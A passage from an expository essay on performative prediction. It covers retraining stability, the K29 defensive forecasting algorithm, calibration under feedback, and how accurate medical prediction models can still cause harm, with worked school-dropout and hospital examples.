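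Miller and colleagues also describe a case in which every model is stable. A nonnegative outcome has mean θx, where x is a known feature and the forecaster chooses θ, so retraining always returns the θ she chose. The best choice is θ = 0, because the outcome is then always zero and she predicts it perfectly. This resembles the case in which everyone fully believes the forecast and follows it, so any forecast comes true.

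### Minimising the risk directly

Since a stable forecast can be the worst one, a forecaster can instead try to minimize performative risk directly. This is easiest when the risk is convex in θ, because any locally best θ is then the best overall. Miller and colleagues proved that the risk is convex when ε ≤ γ/(2β) and a condition they call mixture dominance holds. Roughly, the condition compares two sets of data: one from using a model partway between two others, and one from dividing people at random between those two. No fixed model may do worse, on average, on the first set than on the second. Yes-or-no events with a linear reaction satisfy the condition because the two sets have the same distribution.

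So the limit that guarantees a convex risk is half the limit for retraining to converge. With squared error and a straight-line reaction, these limits are slopes of 0.5 and 1. The exam has a slope of 0.8, so retraining converges but the risk is concave. The limit of 0.5 is for the worst case, and if the line falls as p rises, the risk is convex however steep the line is.

The limit can also disappear when the outcome is a quantity. Miller and colleagues consider a forecast of the winning margin in an election, where predicting a large margin may persuade people not to vote. Suppose the margin is m + bp plus random noise whose spread the forecast does not affect. The performative risk is then a constant plus (m + bp − p)², which is convex for any b. If b is −2, retraining diverges, as it did for the poll with a strong underdog effect, but the risk is still lowest at p = m/3, which is easy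 to calculate. This optimal forecast is also the stable one, because the forecaster cannot make the result more predictable.

The forecaster usually doesn't know the reaction. One option is to try models slightly different from the current one and move towards whichever does better. This works if the risk is convex, but it can need a lot of data when the model has many parameters. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for reactions that shift the data in proportion to θ. The forecaster first uses randomly chosen models, records the data, and fits a straight line to the reaction. She then uses the line to simulate the data that any other model would produce, and chooses the model with the lowest simulated risk.

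In example A, the school can find the optimum from two forecasts. If it publishes 0.2 for one random group of students and 0.8 for another, the dropout rates will be 0.52 and 0.28. The line through those points is 0.6 − 0.4p, so the school can calculate the optimum of 0.444 without more rounds of retraining. In example B, the same two forecasts lead to dropout rates of 0.7 and 0.2, and the line through those points puts the optimum at about 0.48. But if the school publishes 0.48, nobody gets tutoring and 70% drop out. The method depends on knowing the general shape of the reaction in advance, and its random first stage raises the same ethical problem as random predictions in medicine.

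Miller and colleagues tested the approach on the simulated bank, comparing it with forms of retraining that take small steps. These are based on *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, which distinguishes between updating a model, which doesn't change the data, and deploying it, which does. When the reaction was weak, the two-stage method was clearly more accurate than retraining after a few thousand samples. The trial-and-error method was also more accurate than retraining, but hadn't fully converged after a million samples. When the reaction was far too strong for the theory to cover, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while retraining soon stopped improving.

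This test favours the two-stage method, because the simulated applicants change their features exactly as the method assumes. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how real people responded to a series of different models, so the evidence for all of these methods comes from simulations.

### What later work changed about convergence

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that the convergence rate from 2020 is the best possible for plain retraining. For some problems, including example A, the error shrinks by a factor of only εβ/γ per round. Faster convergence therefore requires extra assumptions or a different method.

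They suggest training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Averaging the last two rounds helps because a forecast that is too high often follows one that is too low. With the reaction function 1 − p, plain retraining alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. With averaging, the next forecasts are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.575, and they approach 0.5. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging raises the limit from 1 to about 1.155, an improvement they call modest. Their proof uses a different version of the condition, which measures the strength of the reaction by changes in the predictions instead of the parameters. Averaging leaves the set of stable models unchanged, so it doesn't help in example B, which has none.

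A cruder way to meet the condition is to add curvature to the loss, for example by penalising large values of θ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this can make the solution worse. With the reaction function 1 − p, adding a penalty of p² to the squared error makes retraining converge to a forecast of 1/3, but the event then happens two-thirds of the time.

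For stronger reactions, there is probably no fast general method for finding stable models. Anagnostides and colleagues show that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone. Computer scientists call such problems PPAD-complete and doubt that any fast algorithm exists for them. The problem is this hard even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with θ. How far above 1 the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required, and the paper gives a fast algorithm for a very narrow band just above 1.

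This result concerns the worst case for models with many parameters, so it matters less for a single forecast. If g is continuous, a forecaster who doesn't know it can still find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the search interval, as long as she publishes each trial forecast to a group and counts the outcomes. This works however steep g is, provided each group is large enough to give a reliable frequency.

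The halving method and all the convergence results above fail in example B because the reaction jumps. Perdomo reaches stability without any smoothness condition by calibrating the forecasts directly and letting the forecaster choose between them at random.

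## Calibrating forecasts without knowing how people will react

A forecaster can keep her average error small without understanding why she makes errors. If more students have dropped out than she forecast, she raises her next forecast, and if fewer have, she lowers it. Perdomo showed that a refined version of this method works for every reaction function, including discontinuous ones, and concluded that accurate prediction of social events is always possible. Whether this answers Morgenstern depends on what counts as accurate.

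Perdomo and Recht (2025) begin *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* with a very weak requirement, that the average forecast should match the frequency of the event. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0 first, and after that always publishes the previous outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Her forecasts are the outcomes shifted by one place, so after T forecasts the two totals differ by at most 1 and the averages by at most 1/T. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary picks each one after reading the forecast.

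In example B, about 53% of students would get a dropout forecast of 0% under this rule, and 70% of them would drop out. The rest would get a forecast of 100%, and 20% of them would drop out. The average forecast and the dropout rate would both be about 47%, so a forecast needs to pass stricter tests than matching the average to be of any use to a student. (The calculations for examples A and B, here and below, do not come from any of the papers.)

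### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

A forecast can be calibrated for a whole school and still be too high for girls and too low for boys, because the errors cancel. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring that, within every group in a chosen collection, the event happens for a fraction v of the members given forecast v.

Perdomo writes the requirement in terms of tests, which are functions c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p. A forecaster passes a test if the average of c(x, p)(y − p), where y is the outcome, is close to zero. Suppose c(x, p) is 1 for girls with a forecast of 0.3 and 0 for everyone else. The average is then those girls' share of all students times the amount by which their dropout rate exceeds 0.3, so it is zero exactly when 30% of them drop out.

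The definition for published forecasts allows the forecaster to choose at random. A randomised predictor f draws the forecast p for a person with features x from a distribution f(x). It is performatively multicalibrated for a collection of tests C, to within an error ε, if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C,

where E is the average over people, over the random draw of p, and over the outcome y that follows when the forecaster publishes p. Ordinary multicalibration is the special case in which y does not depend on p.

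The choice of C determines how demanding this is. If C contains only the constant test c = 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, and copying the last outcome passes. If C contains every bounded test, the forecast for each kind of person must equal the probability it brings about, so it must be a fixed point of that person's reaction function. Most of Perdomo's results concern collections between these extremes.

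Outcome indistinguishability is another way to describe the same property. It compares the real records of features, forecasts and outcomes with a copy in which a biased coin flip replaces each outcome, coming up "yes" with the forecast probability p. A distinguisher is a procedure that reads a record and outputs 1 or 0. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable to a collection of distinguishers if each one outputs 1 almost equally often on the real records and on the copy. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) presents this as a computational version of the scientific method. If the collection contains every efficient procedure, even a very sceptical scientist cannot refute the forecasts by observation alone.

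For yes-or-no events, a distinguisher A amounts to the test c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0), so the two definitions are equivalent. Perdomo points out that when forecasts influence outcomes, someone reading the records may mistake the forecaster for an excellent observer who has no effect on anything. The head teacher in example A could make this mistake about the forecast of 3/7.

### Forecasting against an opponent who reads the forecast

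Perdomo designs the forecaster to handle the worst possible reaction function, without trying to learn the actual one. He uses a game between a learner and an opponent traditionally named Nature. In each round, the learner commits to a rule that gives a forecast for any set of features. Nature sees the rule, then picks a person and that person's outcome. The learner succeeds if, for every test c, the running total of c(x, p)(p − y) grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever Nature does. Nature can choose any outcomes that real people could produce, so an algorithm that always succeeds in the game also succeeds with every reaction function.

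No such algorithm exists for ordinary calibration. In a standard counterexample due to Dawid, Nature makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevents it otherwise. Forecasts below 0.5 are then all too low, and the rest are all too high, by at least 0.5 in each case. Oakes (1985) proved a related negative result in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Gordon Belot describes a very weak requirement he calls high-low calibration, which checks only two sets of days, those with forecasts of at least 0.5 and those with forecasts below it. For any forecasting system, Nature can produce a sequence on which the system fails even this requirement. Example B is a milder version of Dawid's counterexample, with dropout rates of 0.7 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0.

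Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who may choose her forecasts at random can bring them as close as she likes to the observed frequencies. This works because the opponent who picks the outcomes must do so without knowing which forecast was drawn. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent in this literature as one who sees everything the forecaster does except her randomisation.

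The assumption that outcomes cannot depend on the drawn forecast suits a weather forecaster but not a school, which sees the forecast before deciding whom to tutor. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls forecasts that are seen before the outcome is decided "leaky". No procedure can guarantee ordinary calibration for them, even with randomisation, because Dawid's opponent can see the drawn forecast before choosing the outcome.

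Foster and Hart relax the test. Suppose it rained on 10 of the 200 days when the forecast was 30.01%, and on 80 of the 100 days when it was 29.99%. Under ordinary calibration, the two forecasts are judged separately, and both are badly wrong. Together they cover 300 days, 90 of them rainy, so 30% is right. Smooth calibration combines nearby forecasts in this way, with weights that fall off gradually as the forecasts get further apart. Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration against any opponent without randomising, even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Against Dawid's opponent, she can forecast 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains only on the even days, which are half of all days, and all her forecasts are close to 50%.

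If people react through a fixed and continuous g, smooth calibration requires most forecasts to be near fixed points of g. Forecasts close to any number p all lead to outcomes close to g(p), so they can only be right on average if g(p) is close to p. In example A, a smoothly calibrated forecaster will end up publishing about 3/7, the fixed point, in most years, even if she has never heard of the school's policy. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, proved in 1954 that such a fixed point exists.

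### The K29 algorithm

Perdomo uses an algorithm named K29 from Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), who came to the problem through betting. In their game a third player, Skeptic, bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply. A stake of s wins him s(y − p), and if he can grow rich, the forecasts are bad. Suppose Skeptic has to announce beforehand what he would stake on each possible forecast, as a continuous function S(p). The forecaster can then always stop him winning:

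- If S(p) is zero for some p, she publishes that p, and Skeptic stakes nothing.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, she publishes 1. Skeptic is then betting that the outcome will exceed 1, which it can't.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, she publishes 0, and his bet fails for the same reason.

According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Levin essentially had this idea earlier, and others later rediscovered it. K29 applies it to calibration by building Skeptic's stake from the forecaster's past errors.

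The algorithm needs a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two cases are in their features and forecasts. For a finite collection of tests, one can multiply c(x, p) by c(x′, p′) for each test and add up the products. In round t the forecaster does the following:

1. She observes the new person's features x and looks up the error y − p in each earlier round.
2. For any candidate forecast p, she can compute S(p), the sum of these past errors, each weighted by the similarity between its case and the new case with forecast p. A positive S(p) means that in similar cases her forecasts have been too low.
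3. If S(1) ≥ 0, she publishes 1. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, she publishes 0.
4. If neither holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere in between. She computes S(0.5). If it is positive she keeps the upper half of the interval, and if it is negative she keeps the lower half. She repeats this with the midpoint of what remains, and publishes the final midpoint.

The binary search in step 4 resembles the halving method for finding a fixed point of g, but it requires no trial forecasts, because the forecaster searches a function computed from her own records. She can evaluate that function as often as she likes before publishing.

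To prove that this works, let W be the running total of c(x, p)(y − p) for each test c. A new round changes W² by 2Wc(x, p)(y − p) plus the square of c(x, p)(y − p). The first term sums to 2(y − p)S(p) over all the tests, and steps 3 and 4 ensure that this is never positive, whatever y is. The squares are at most 1 each if the tests lie between −1 and 1. So with |C| tests, the sum of the squared totals is at most |C|T after T rounds, and no single total exceeds √(|C|T). The average error on each test is therefore at most √(|C|/T), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

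Example B shows what the algorithm does when no fixed point exists. Suppose the forecaster publishes one forecast a year for a large year group, and y is the share of the group who drop out. If the forecaster uses two tests, c = 1 and c = p, the similarity of two forecasts p and p′ is 1 + pp′.

| Year | S(0) | S(1) | Forecast | Share who drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −1.60 | 0 | 0.7 |
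| 3 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −1.16 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.71 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.31 | −1.11 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.79 | −0.53 | 0.60 | 0.2 |

The early forecasts vary widely, but in the long run they cluster around 0.5. When the forecast is below 0.5, it is too low by more than 0.2, and when it is 0.5 or higher, it is too high by at least 0.3. So (p − 0.5)(y − p) is negative whenever p is not 0.5, and its size is at least 0.2 times the distance from p to 0.5. This product is a combination of the two tests, so K29 keeps its average close to zero. The average distance of the forecasts from 0.5 must therefore shrink to zero.

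Vovk and colleagues tried K29 on 1,000 random bits and found its forecasts almost indistinguishable from a standard running estimate of the frequency. When they added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, the forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and rose again after the second, but paused around 0.5. Their first derivation of the algorithm was informal, and *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* later proved its properties.

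### From a running forecast to a single predictor

K29 produces a new forecasting rule in every round, but a school usually wants one rule for next year's students. Perdomo combines the rules from many rounds into one. The forecaster runs the online algorithm for n rounds on people drawn at random from the population, publishing each forecast, observing each outcome, and keeping all n rules. For each new person, she picks one of the n rules with equal probability and publishes its forecast.

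Theorem 3.4 of his paper limits the error of this randomised predictor. With probability at least 1 − δ over the people who happened to turn up, every test c in C satisfies

|E[c(x, p)(p − y)]| ≤ Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Regret(n) bounds the online algorithm's running total for any test after n rounds, so for K29 with a finite collection the first term is √(|C|/n). The second term accounts for sampling error. In each round, the sampled person's outcome differs from the average outcome the same rule would give over the population, but these differences have no systematic direction. A standard inequality implies that their sum is very unlikely to grow much faster than √n.

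This argument doesn't require g to be smooth, because the people in the sample react to the same numbers that later people will see. The error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Perdomo notes that no method can improve on this rate in general. Even estimating a fixed probability from n cases has an error of that order, so the forecast's influence on outcomes doesn't make the rate worse.

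The guarantee can still be weak in practice. With 100 tests and δ = 0.05, it limits the error to about 0.21 after 10,000 people and about 0.02 after a million. The test for a group multiplies the group's error by its share of the population, so if the group is 5% of all students, a limit of 0.02 on the test allows its average forecast to be wrong by 0.4. The true errors are probably smaller, since bounds of this kind are pessimistic, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The bound is tighter for some collections of tests, such as a set of linear functions of the features, where the first term is only √(2/n), however many features there are.

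Unlike the online game, the conversion also requires that the population and its reactions stay the same between the n rounds and the predictor's later use, and that the forecaster see each outcome before she chooses the next rule. A school that must wait three years to learn whether a student dropped out could not run 10,000 rounds one at a time.

### Why these forecasts are performatively stable

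Theorem 4.2 connects calibration to the stable models of the previous section. Let the outcome be a yes-or-no event, let the loss be half the squared error, and let H be a class of predictors h, each giving a forecast h(x) from the features. Suppose f is performatively multicalibrated, to within ε, for the test p − ½ and for the test h(x) − ½ for every h in H. Then, on the data that f produces, the average loss of f is at most 2ε higher than that of any predictor in H.

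Perdomo proves this through outcome indistinguishability, but for squared error a line of algebra is enough:

½(h − y)² − ½(p − y)² = ½(h − p)² + (h − p)(p − y).

The first term on the right is never negative. In the second term, h − p equals (h − ½) − (p − ½), and by assumption the average of each part multiplied by p − y is within ε of zero. So the rival's average loss is lower by at most 2ε.

Perdomo objects that the smoothness conditions in earlier convergence proofs exclude ordinary cases such as a school counsellor who helps every student on one side of a cut-off. In example B, where retraining never settles, K29 and the conversion produce an approximately stable randomised predictor. Such a predictor can still be as bad as the exam forecast of 0.5, and Perdomo's Theorem 5.1 gives another example. He concludes that online calibration leads naturally to stability but not to optimality.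 In earlier work, he and Kim sought optimality by learning the response itself.

### What a student in example B is told

The claim that calibrated forecasts are always achievable is hardest to believe for example B, where every forecast is wrong by at least 20 points. Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.49 with probability 0.6 and 0.51 with probability 0.4. Students with a forecast of 0.49 get no tutoring, and 70% of them drop out, while students with a forecast of 0.51 get tutoring, and 20% drop out. The overall dropout rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, almost equal to the average forecast of 0.498.

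But every student receives one number or the other. Those who receive 0.49 face a risk of 0.7, and those who receive 0.51 face a risk of 0.2. The forecasts are wrong by 21 and 31 percentage points, and the group at higher risk receives the lower forecast. The errors balance only on average across the two groups.

The formal guarantee allows this because it covers only tests that are continuous in p. For the two forecasts above, the average of c(p)(y − p) is 0.126c(0.49) − 0.124c(0.51). A continuous test has nearly the same value at 0.49 and 0.51, so the two terms almost cancel. With c(p) = p, for example, the average is −0.0015. If the forecaster moves the two numbers closer to 0.5, the average tends to zero for every continuous test fixed beforehand. But for a test that is 1 below 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.126, and moving the numbers closer together never reduces it below 0.12.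 This test is half of Belot's high-low requirement.

Randomisation cannot repair this. When everyone has the same reaction function, all the people who receive the number v have the event with probability g(v). If g has no fixed point, g(v) differs from v for every number the forecaster might publish, however she chooses it. Calibration value by value is therefore impossible in example B. (If people differ, it may be possible in a weak sense, as with the statewide forecast that was right only on average across schools.)

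Vovk and colleagues defend the weaker standard by pointing out that an observer who can measure forecasts only to a finite precision would never detect the failure. This defense is reasonable for weather, but the school in example B distinguishes 0.49 from 0.51 because its tutoring rule depends on the difference. If it makes the obvious comparison between tutored students and the others, it will find a dropout rate of 20% among students with a forecast of 51%. The discontinuity that makes calibration hard also gives someone a reason to compare outcomes on both sides of it.

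Stability has a similar gap, because the rivals in Theorem 4.2 see only a student's features. The mixture has a squared error of 0.255, and a rival who predicts 0.5 for everyone would have an error of 0.25 on the same data, so the mixture is very nearly stable against such rivals. But a rival who also saw which number the forecaster had drawn could predict 0.7 for one group and 0.2 for the other, with an error of 0.19.

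A district that needs to budget for 1,000 students can use the mixture to plan for about 500 dropping out, but the mixture isn't useful to a student or parent, who would be better off knowing the school's rule than the forecast.

The random draw would help the student more if it were part of the school's decision. Suppose the school tutored by lottery, with the chance of a place rising evenly from 0 at a forecast of 0.45 to 1 at a forecast of 0.55. The reaction function would then be continuous and would cross the diagonal at about 0.492. The forecaster could publish that number for everyone, and it would be right for each student before the lottery. About 42% of students would get tutoring, much as before. But the school would have to change its rule, and the forecaster can't do that herself.

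### Calibrated probabilities without useful prediction sets

Some forecasters publish a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. Conformal prediction uses past data to build sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. For a yes-or-no event, the set can be "yes", "no" or both, and a set with both is always right but gives no information about the outcome.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines when a forecaster can guarantee informative sets at a stable forecast. It measures the strength of the reaction by a number L, which in examples like A is the steepest slope of g. When L is below 1, informative sets are possible, but the forecaster needs roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as she would without feedback, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no procedure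 with a finite amount of data can guarantee both the chosen frequency and a set that ever leaves an outcome out.

Their proof compares two populations. In one, the probability of the event is the forecast plus a small amount e, capped at 1 − e. In the other, it is the forecast minus e, but never below e. The only stable forecast is 1 − e in the first population and e in the second, so at these forecasts the event nearly always happens in the first and almost never in the second. Yet whatever number the forecaster publishes, the two probabilities differ by at most 2e. If e is small enough for her sample size, she can't tell which population she has, so she has to include both outcomes.

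This does not contradict Perdomo. In either population, a forecast of 0.5 is wrong by only e, so a forecaster who always publishes 0.5 is almost perfectly calibrated. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that calibration concerns whether probabilities are right on average and does not require ruling anything out. Their result is about the worst case for a given L, so a particular population that reacts strongly may still allow informative sets.

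### Whether passing the tests shows knowledge

A forecaster who copies the last outcome passes the test of averages without knowing anything about the future. K29 passes much harder tests in the same way, by correcting past errors, and its guarantee holds even if past and future outcomes are unrelated. So there is reason to doubt that a good calibration record shows any expertise. Perdomo and Recht raise this doubt themselves, describing a forecaster who "cooks" the books to make predictions look good.

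Published forecasts make the doubt more serious. In example B the forecasts end up near 0.5 because that is the school's threshold, not because of anything about the students. If the school moved its threshold to 0.4, K29's forecasts would gather around 0.4. The forecasts would then lead the school to tutor 60% of the students, and the overall dropout rate would fall to 40%. The forecasts would look just as accurate as before.

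One reply is that calibration was never meant to measure expertise by itself, and that differences in expertise can show up in squared error, as they did for the two hospital forecasters. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. A calibrated forecaster who knows the pattern has a squared error of 0, while one who always forecasts 50% has a squared error of 0.25. This comparison works for rain, but a forecaster who influences the event may have a low squared error because of that influence, as in example C.

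Another reply is to use more tests. Vovk and colleagues let the tests depend on the features, so a forecaster who ignores useful features will fail. If a school includes a test for students with many absences, the forecaster has to take absences into account, at least on average. The knowledge then comes from whoever chose the features and tests, which seems right, since K29 only does the arithmetic.

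Dawid (1985) offers a stronger defence in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*. He proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his calibration criterion must agree in the long run, and argued that the agreed values can be treated as objectively correct, given the information the forecasters used. If so, passing is strong evidence of knowledge. But although a forecaster can always pass more lenient tests, the high-low counterexample shows that no method can meet a criterion strict enough to force this agreement for every sequence.

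Dawid's theorem also concerns forecasts of the same outcomes. The two hospitals in example C each produce their own outcomes, so their forecasts never agree even though both are right. Neither forecast is the objectively correct chance of survival for these patients.

Perdomo and Recht separate the algorithm from the assumption that the past resembles the future. Anyone can compute the frequency of past events, but it is a forecast only if the process that produced them stays stable. Any practical use of K29's forecasts depends on that assumption, although its calibration guarantee does not. For a school, the assumption includes the school's own behaviour. If the school hires more tutors or moves its threshold, the converted predictor loses its guarantee. K29 would adjust, but only after publishing enough wrong forecasts, since it has no model of what tutoring does.

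## Why calibrated and stable forecasts can still do harm

A calibration test compares a published forecast with what happened afterward. A forecast does harm if it leads to a worse outcome than another forecast would have. The records show only what happened under the published forecast, so no calibration test on them can detect harm, however many people they cover.

Suppose the hospital in example C publishes a survival forecast of 0.2 for everyone. Its doctors withhold the treatment, and 20% of the patients survive. Suppose a second hospital also publishes 0.2, but the treatment doesn't work there, so 20% of patients survive whatever the forecast is. Apart from chance, the two hospitals' records are identical, so any test that uses only features, forecasts and outcomes must give the same result for both. This includes the strictest form of multicalibration, which the forecast of 0.2 passes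 at both hospitals because it is a fixed point. But the forecast causes 500 deaths per 1,000 patients at the first hospital, where 700 would have survived under a forecast of 0.7, and none at the second.

A calibration test is no better at finding harm when the forecaster publishes more than one forecast. Suppose a forecaster at the first hospital tosses a coin for each patient and publishes either 0.2 or 0.7. The patients are all alike, but about 20% of those given the low forecast survive, compared with about 70% of those given the high one. She is perfectly calibrated at both values, and her records look as if she can tell which patients will live. Someone who only checked her calibration would find nothing wrong, but anyone who knew about the coin could treat the records as a randomised experiment and conclude that the high forecast saves lives.

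### Poor accuracy and bad outcomes

Calibration and retraining give no reason to prefer either fixed point in example C, and the Brier score is lower, and so better, at the harmful one (0.16 against 0.21). At a fixed point with forecast p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is the same for 0.2 as for 0.8. Treating these patients therefore improves the score only if it raises their survival rate above 80%. A treatment that raised it from 20% to 75% would save 550 lives per 1,000 patients but worsen the score.

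Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving people to a new distribution that is easier to predict. Suppose the hospital now publishes 0.7 and the forecaster considers switching to 0.2. On the current data, where 70% of patients survive, a forecast of 0.2 would have a squared error of 0.46, much worse than the 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7. But if the hospital published 0.2, the doctors would stop treating, survival would fall to 20%, and the error would fall to 0.16. The whole improvement comes from steering, because the error falls only when more patients die and outcomes become easier to predict.

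In example C, the harmful forecast is at least accurate. Perdomo's Theorem 5.1 gives a case in which a forecast passes the calibration tests and is about as inaccurate as possible. Everyone has the reaction function g(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 for forecasts above it. The event follows the forecast almost exactly, but no forecast is a fixed point. The forecaster publishes 0.5 half the time and 0.5 + α the other half, where α is a small number. One forecast is then slightly too low and the other slightly too high, and for a test c the average of c(p)(y − p) is

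0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)).

This shrinks to zero with α for every continuous test, so she can be as nearly calibrated in this sense as she likes. But her squared error is about 0.25, no better than calling a coin toss 50%. If she published 0 for everyone, the event would happen 1% of the time and her squared error would be 0.01. Publishing 1 would do equally well. (Strictly, the worst single forecasts are 0.49 and 0.51, by a margin of 0.0001.)

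Every forecast in this example, including the forecasts of 0 and 1, is wrong by exactly one percentage point. The mixture passes the tests only because its errors cancel. A forecaster who published 1 for everyone would always be one point too high. With enough data, a calibration test would detect this error, although her forecasts would be far more informative than the mixture.

The theorem adds to Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that the only stable model can be the worst one. In their example, this happens when the strength of the reaction, ε, is above γ/(2β). Retraining converges as long as ε is below γ/β, so when ε is between these two limits, retraining reliably leads to the worst model.

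Perdomo's theorem is about accuracy, and he doesn't specify the event. If the event is survival, the two most accurate forecasts have opposite consequences:

| Case | Forecast | Expected squared error | Patients who survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example C | 0.2 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Example C | 0.7 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Theorem 5.1 | 0.5 or just above, at random | 0.25 | 50% |
| Theorem 5.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
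| Theorem 5.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

So a calibrated forecast can fail by being much less accurate than another forecast would have been, or by bringing about a worse outcome. Lowering the squared error addresses only poor accuracy, and in example C it makes the outcome worse.

Neither failure can be large if people react only weakly to forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together in that case, which limits the loss of accuracy. Harm is limited too, because if the slope of g never exceeds ε in size, changing the forecast can't change the probability of the event by more than ε. A school that responds to a forecast only by sending a letter home probably has little to worry about. The danger is greatest where a threshold decides who gets an effective treatment, as in much of medicine.

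### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Medical researchers usually judge a prediction model by how well it ranks patients, and check its calibration much less often. The standard measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The coin-tossing forecaster in example C would have an AUC of about 0.75.

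*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can keep or improve its AUC while its use makes patients worse off. In its main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, and experts advise it to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre decides to reserve the therapy for the patients likely to live longest, and its researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who would.

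In an invented example, half of the centre's 1,000 patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The centre treats patients whose forecast is above 0.5, and after a year it retrains the model on the new data.

| | Everyone treated | Model in use | Model retrained |
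|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, slow tumours | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forecast, fast tumours | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Survival, slow tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast tumours | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Survivors per 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 400 |

The AUC and the Brier score both improve, and the retrained model is calibrated and stable, but 100 more patients die. If the centre had treated only the fast tumours, it would have halved its use of radiotherapy without any of these extra deaths, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

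Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This definition concerns how well the model ranks patients, not its calibration, and it can conflict with the ordinary meaning of the term. The model first forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which was accurate until the centre acted on it and survival fell to 20%. The outcome moved away from the forecast, but the model still counts as self-fulfilling by their definition because the patients it ranked lower did even worse than before.

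Their general result concerns two groups of patients and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The new policy treats only the group with the higher forecast, so it changes the treatment of only one group. By Proposition 5, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment makes the event at least as likely in both groups. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the group with the lower forecast loses the treatment, so the event becomes less common there. If it used to treat no one, the group with the higher forecast gains the treatment, so the event becomes more common there. Either way, the gap between the groups widens, unless the treatment has no effect. If the treatment makes the event less likely in both groups, the AUC falls.

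A model does harm if the policy based on it gives some group a worse outcome than the old policy did. By Proposition 7, this happens exactly when the new policy takes away a treatment that helped a group or adds one that hurts it. Suppose the event is survival, the hospital used to treat everyone, and the treatment helps both groups. Then every model that leads the hospital to treat only one group does harm, however accurate it is on past data, and none of these models lowers the AUC.

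This definition of harm covers only the event that the model predicts. Withdrawing a treatment that slightly prolongs life therefore counts as harmful even if the hospital has good reasons, such as severe side effects or a shortage of machines. The radiotherapy example avoids this difficulty because the patients who still get the therapy suffer its side effects without benefiting.

### What a change in AUC can reveal

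Within this simple setting, someone who knows the old policy can work out from the change in AUC whether the model did harm:

| Event | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Desirable, such as survival | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
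| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

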